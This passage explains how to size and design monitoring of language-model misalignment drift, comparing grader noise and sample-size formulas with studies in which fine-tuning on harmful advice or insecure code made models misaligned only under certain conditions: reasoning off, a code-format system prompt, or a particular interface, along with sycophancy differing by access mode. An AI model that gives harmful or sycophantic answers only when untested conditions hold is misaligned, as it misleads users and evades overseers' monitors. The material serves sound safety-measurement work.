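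Kaplan also separated the sources of noise. When the classifier scored 600 answers a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. Its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the models' answers. In the optimization study, the grader's share was 8% to 12%. Kaplan concludes that adding questions improves precision more than using a better grader would.

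That advice doesn't apply to the running example. Rescoring reveals only inconsistent errors, so a grader that wrongly flags the same harmless output every time appears to add no noise. Such errors matter less in Kaplan's tests, where 5% to 37% of the answers were not aligned to begin with. When only 1% of outputs are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% means about half the flags are wrong. A perfect grader would cut the budget from 218,000 labels per group to about 92,000.

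The minimum detectable drifts can be compared with those from the formula for independent samples. Kaplan pools both answers to each paraphrase, so each version contributes 30 × 6 × 2 = 360 answers. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the formula gives a minimum detectable drift of 2.8 × √(2a(1−a)/360), where a is the aligned rate. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Model | Aligned rate | Formula | Reported by Kaplan |
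|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | 4.5 | 2.5–3.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | about 85% | 7.5 | 6.5–8.0 |
| Llama | about 63% | 10 | 8.3–10.8 |

The formula is close for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, but partly because two errors cancel. Kaplan reduces the noise by pairing both versions' answers to the same paraphrase, but paraphrases of a question tend to get similar answers, which increases the noise. Across six comparisons, this correlation multiplied the variance by 0.9 to 3.0.

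With reasoning on, Kaplan's instrument is more precise than the formula predicts. The correlation made almost no difference in the comparison behind the 3.2-point figure, so pairing had its full effect. The aligned rate was also sometimes above 95%, but even at 98% the formula gives 2.9 points, more than the lowest reported figure. An operator relying on the formula would have asked for up to three times as many answers as needed in this case, and at worst about 15% too few in the others.

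This agreement supports the formula's estimate of the noise, but it is weaker evidence about power, because Kaplan calculated each minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors and did not count detections in repeated trials. The planted changes fit the calculated limits. With reasoning off, the version trained on 25% harmful advice drifted by 4.7 points, which was below the 8.0 points that the comparison could detect and was not statistically significant. With reasoning on, the version trained on 90% harmful advice showed a clear drift of 8.7 points.

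The 35 harmful requests are closest to the running example and give the least precise results, with minimum detectable drifts of 11 to 23 points. Detecting a drift of 0.2 points instead of 11 would take about 108,000 requests if the variance stayed the same.

The instrument can also be used to check whether the rise in misalignment rate that Kaplan began with, from 0.4% to 0.9%, is real. Detecting a rise of that size with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. If correlation between answers triples the variance, as it did in one comparison, it takes about 12,000. Many published rates come from only eight questions, and asking those eight thousands of times would not show how the model behaves on others.

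### Drift that the test condition hides

A monitor can pass all of these checks and still miss a large change because it samples the model under the wrong conditions, such as through the wrong interface. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four assistants both sides of the same personal disputes and recorded how often each told both parties that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this 82.3% of the time through its programming interface and 43% of the time through its consumer website. For most other models and measures of sycophancy, the rate was higher on the website. The study measured a difference between interfaces, not a change over time, but a monitor that uses the programming interface would not detect an update that changed only the website's instructions.

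The wording of the test can also hide a change. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On a standard set of questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to format its answers like code, the rates on the same questions rose to 25% for GPT-4o and 43% for GPT-4.1.

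An operator can add test conditions, but each one needs its own sample. Testing the 20 categories under two conditions means 40 tests, which raises the requirement from 218,000 to about 245,000 labels per group in each condition. The total for both conditions and both periods would be about 980,000 labels. Knowing which conditions to include is harder, because few people would think to ask general questions in the format of a coding task unless they knew what was in the training data.

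Kaplan's clearest example involves the reasoning setting, which many operators change to save time and money. The same fine-tuned versions of Qwen answered the self-interest questions with reasoning on and off. The figures below show the drift in percentage points from the version trained only on correct advice. Negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
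|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75% harmful advice, the model with reasoning on was statistically indistinguishable from the reference. Scores from a second grader, on a scale of 1 to 7, showed no difference either. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a drift of 30 points. On new medical questions, 2% of answers were harmful when the model reasoned first and 42% when it didn't.

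A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning short. Kaplan does not know exactly why. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly the model's direct answers, or reasoning may bring back the behaviour the model learned in its original safety training.

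Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off. At 75% harmful advice, asking a hundred times as many questions with reasoning on would have narrowed the 95% interval from about five percentage points to half a point. That would have measured a drift of one or two points precisely, but the answers would still not have shown the 30-point drift.
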